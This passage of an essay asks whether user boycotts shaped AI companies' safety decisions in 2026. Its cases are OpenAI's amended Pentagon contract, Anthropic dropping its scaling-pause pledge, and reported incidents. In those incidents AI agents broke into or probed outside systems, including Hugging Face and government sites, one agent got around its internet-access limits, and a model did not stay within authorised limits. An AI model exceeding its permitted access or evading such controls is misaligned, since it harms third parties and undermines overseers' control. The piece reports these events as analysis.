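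Users cannot check whether the department respects the limits, because the work takes place on a classified network. OpenAI says its own filters and security-cleared staff will verify compliance. Users who returned to ChatGPT because of the amendment were therefore relying on OpenAI's word.

### Who moved OpenAI

Altman asked the Pentagon to rework the contract after widespread criticism that it still allowed mass surveillance, according to Axios. Users, employees, lawyers and journalists were pressing him at once, so it is hard to tell whose pressure influenced him.

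OpenAI's employees objected before its users did. Before the company announced the contract, 96 employees had signed an open letter asking its leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Gizmodo. Afterwards Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think the deal was worth it. Noam Brown, another well-known OpenAI researcher, said that the first version of the deal had left too many questions open. OpenAI can replace a subscriber more easily than a leading researcher, who might leave for Anthropic.

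The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* gives users who cancelled their accounts some credit for OpenAI's retreat, but suggests that leaks about the negotiations mattered most. The leaks portrayed Altman as courting the Pentagon while Anthropic was still negotiating with it.

The content of the amendment also suggests that critics' arguments, which Hirschman would call "voice", shaped it more than lost sales did. The amendment mentions data brokers and excludes the NSA. OpenAI could not have learned of those concerns from cancelled subscriptions alone, but lawyers, reporters and employees had raised them, and Altman spent hours answering questions about the contract on X before he went back to the Pentagon.

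Exit may have supplied some of the urgency. Altman told staff that the contract was the right decision but had "extremely difficult brand consequences", according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of press reports. OpenAI could hardly have lost much revenue by 2 March, since people who cancel a monthly plan have usually paid until the next renewal. But its managers and the journalists covering the contract could see Claude above ChatGPT in the App Store. The ranking publicised departures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so exit worked rather like voice.

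This is some of the best evidence that users can influence a provider's safety behaviour. People left, and the company changed its conduct within days, though no law was about to force it to. But the employees might have won the same clauses without users' help. Altman also kept the contract, and he told staff they did not get to weigh in on particular military operations, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. The amendment did not address QuitGPT's demand about political donations.

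### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February, two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that describes how it will limit catastrophic risks. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The new version dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, one executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

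Downloads of Claude doubled within the week and kept rising in March. The new policy may have kept some people from joining, but too few to show up in the figures. Many of the newcomers chose Claude because they thought Anthropic was the company that kept to its principles, and they probably did not know it had just given up one of them.

The pledge seemed to bear more directly on the danger from advanced AI than the Pentagon contract did, but it was much harder for users to care about. It concerned what Anthropic would do in a situation that had not yet arisen, and nobody outside the company could have judged whether its protections were adequate. Users who did object had no obvious alternative, because the head of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

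### The agent break-ins

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing or training had entered or probed other organisations' systems without permission. Unlike the Pentagon contract, these incidents had victims from the start, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The data that Apptopia and Similarweb gave Big Technology cannot show whether users left as a result. Apptopia's figures for shares of daily users cover only January and September. If ChatGPT had lost 3% of its users in the last week of July and won them back in August, these figures would look the same. Claude's downloads were lower in September than in March, but they might have fallen anyway as interest in the Pentagon dispute faded.

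The figures do make a collapse at Anthropic very unlikely. In August, just after the company disclosed its first break-ins, Claude's website had 950 million visits, more than six times as many as a year earlier. In September, Claude users spent an average of 27 minutes a day on it, the longest of any assistant in the comparison. Logins through company accounts, which Similarweb uses as a rough measure of business use, had roughly quadrupled since March. Even that increase is weak evidence of trust in agents, because a business worried about break-ins could have stopped giving agents access to its systems while its staff kept logging in to Claude to write reports.

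A better test would compare daily uninstalls and cancellations in the week before each disclosure with those in the week after. Gemini could serve as a comparison, because if ChatGPT and Claude lost users and Gemini did not, the loss would be hard to attribute to summer holidays.

Both companies halted some of their work after the incidents, giving reasons related to controlling their models. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI attributed that pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access,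 while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. The pauses were meant to prevent further accidents during the company's own work, while this decision concerned a model that would have gone to customers.

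None of these explanations, as reported, includes users leaving. But a company has good reason to present a delay as a matter of principle, so sales may still have played a part. They plausibly did for GPT-6.1 Astra, because a firm that gives an agent access to its files and accounts would be among the first to suffer if the agent exceeded its instructions, and might have sued OpenAI or moved to a rival. OpenAI could have foreseen that before any customer left. A pause in training is harder to explain this way, because customers would mainly have noticed that the next model was late.

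### Why the contract moved people

The clearest difference is that the contract gave users a choice between two companies. Anthropic refused it and OpenAI accepted it within a single day, so users who objected knew which app to delete and which to install. After the break-ins, ChatGPT users who wanted a provider without such incidents could not find one by switching to Claude, as many had done after the contract.

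People could also form an opinion about the contract without knowing anything about AI. Surveillance and weapons are old political subjects, and after Trump attacked Anthropic, many Americans could pick a side based on their view of him. Some of the users who left objected to the Brockmans' donations at least as much as to any risk from ChatGPT. Judging a break-in during testing, however, requires knowing how the company set up the test, how much damage the agents did, and whether a more careful company would have prevented it.

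The QuitGPT campaign benefited from already having a website, a large Instagram audience and a simple request when OpenAI announced the contract. The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter, argues that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, and leaving ChatGPT was both. Claude was free to try and good enough at most tasks that people gave up little by switching. If Claude had been much worse, far fewer people with the same opinions would have switched.

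How dangerous the conduct was seems to have mattered less to users. The contract raised fears about what the military might do with ChatGPT, whereas the agents had already entered real organisations' systems, and the dropped pledge dealt with risks that Anthropic itself calls catastrophic. A provider that watched only its user numbers in 2026 would have learned much more about avoiding an unpopular contract when a rival had just turned it down than about how carefully to test an agent.
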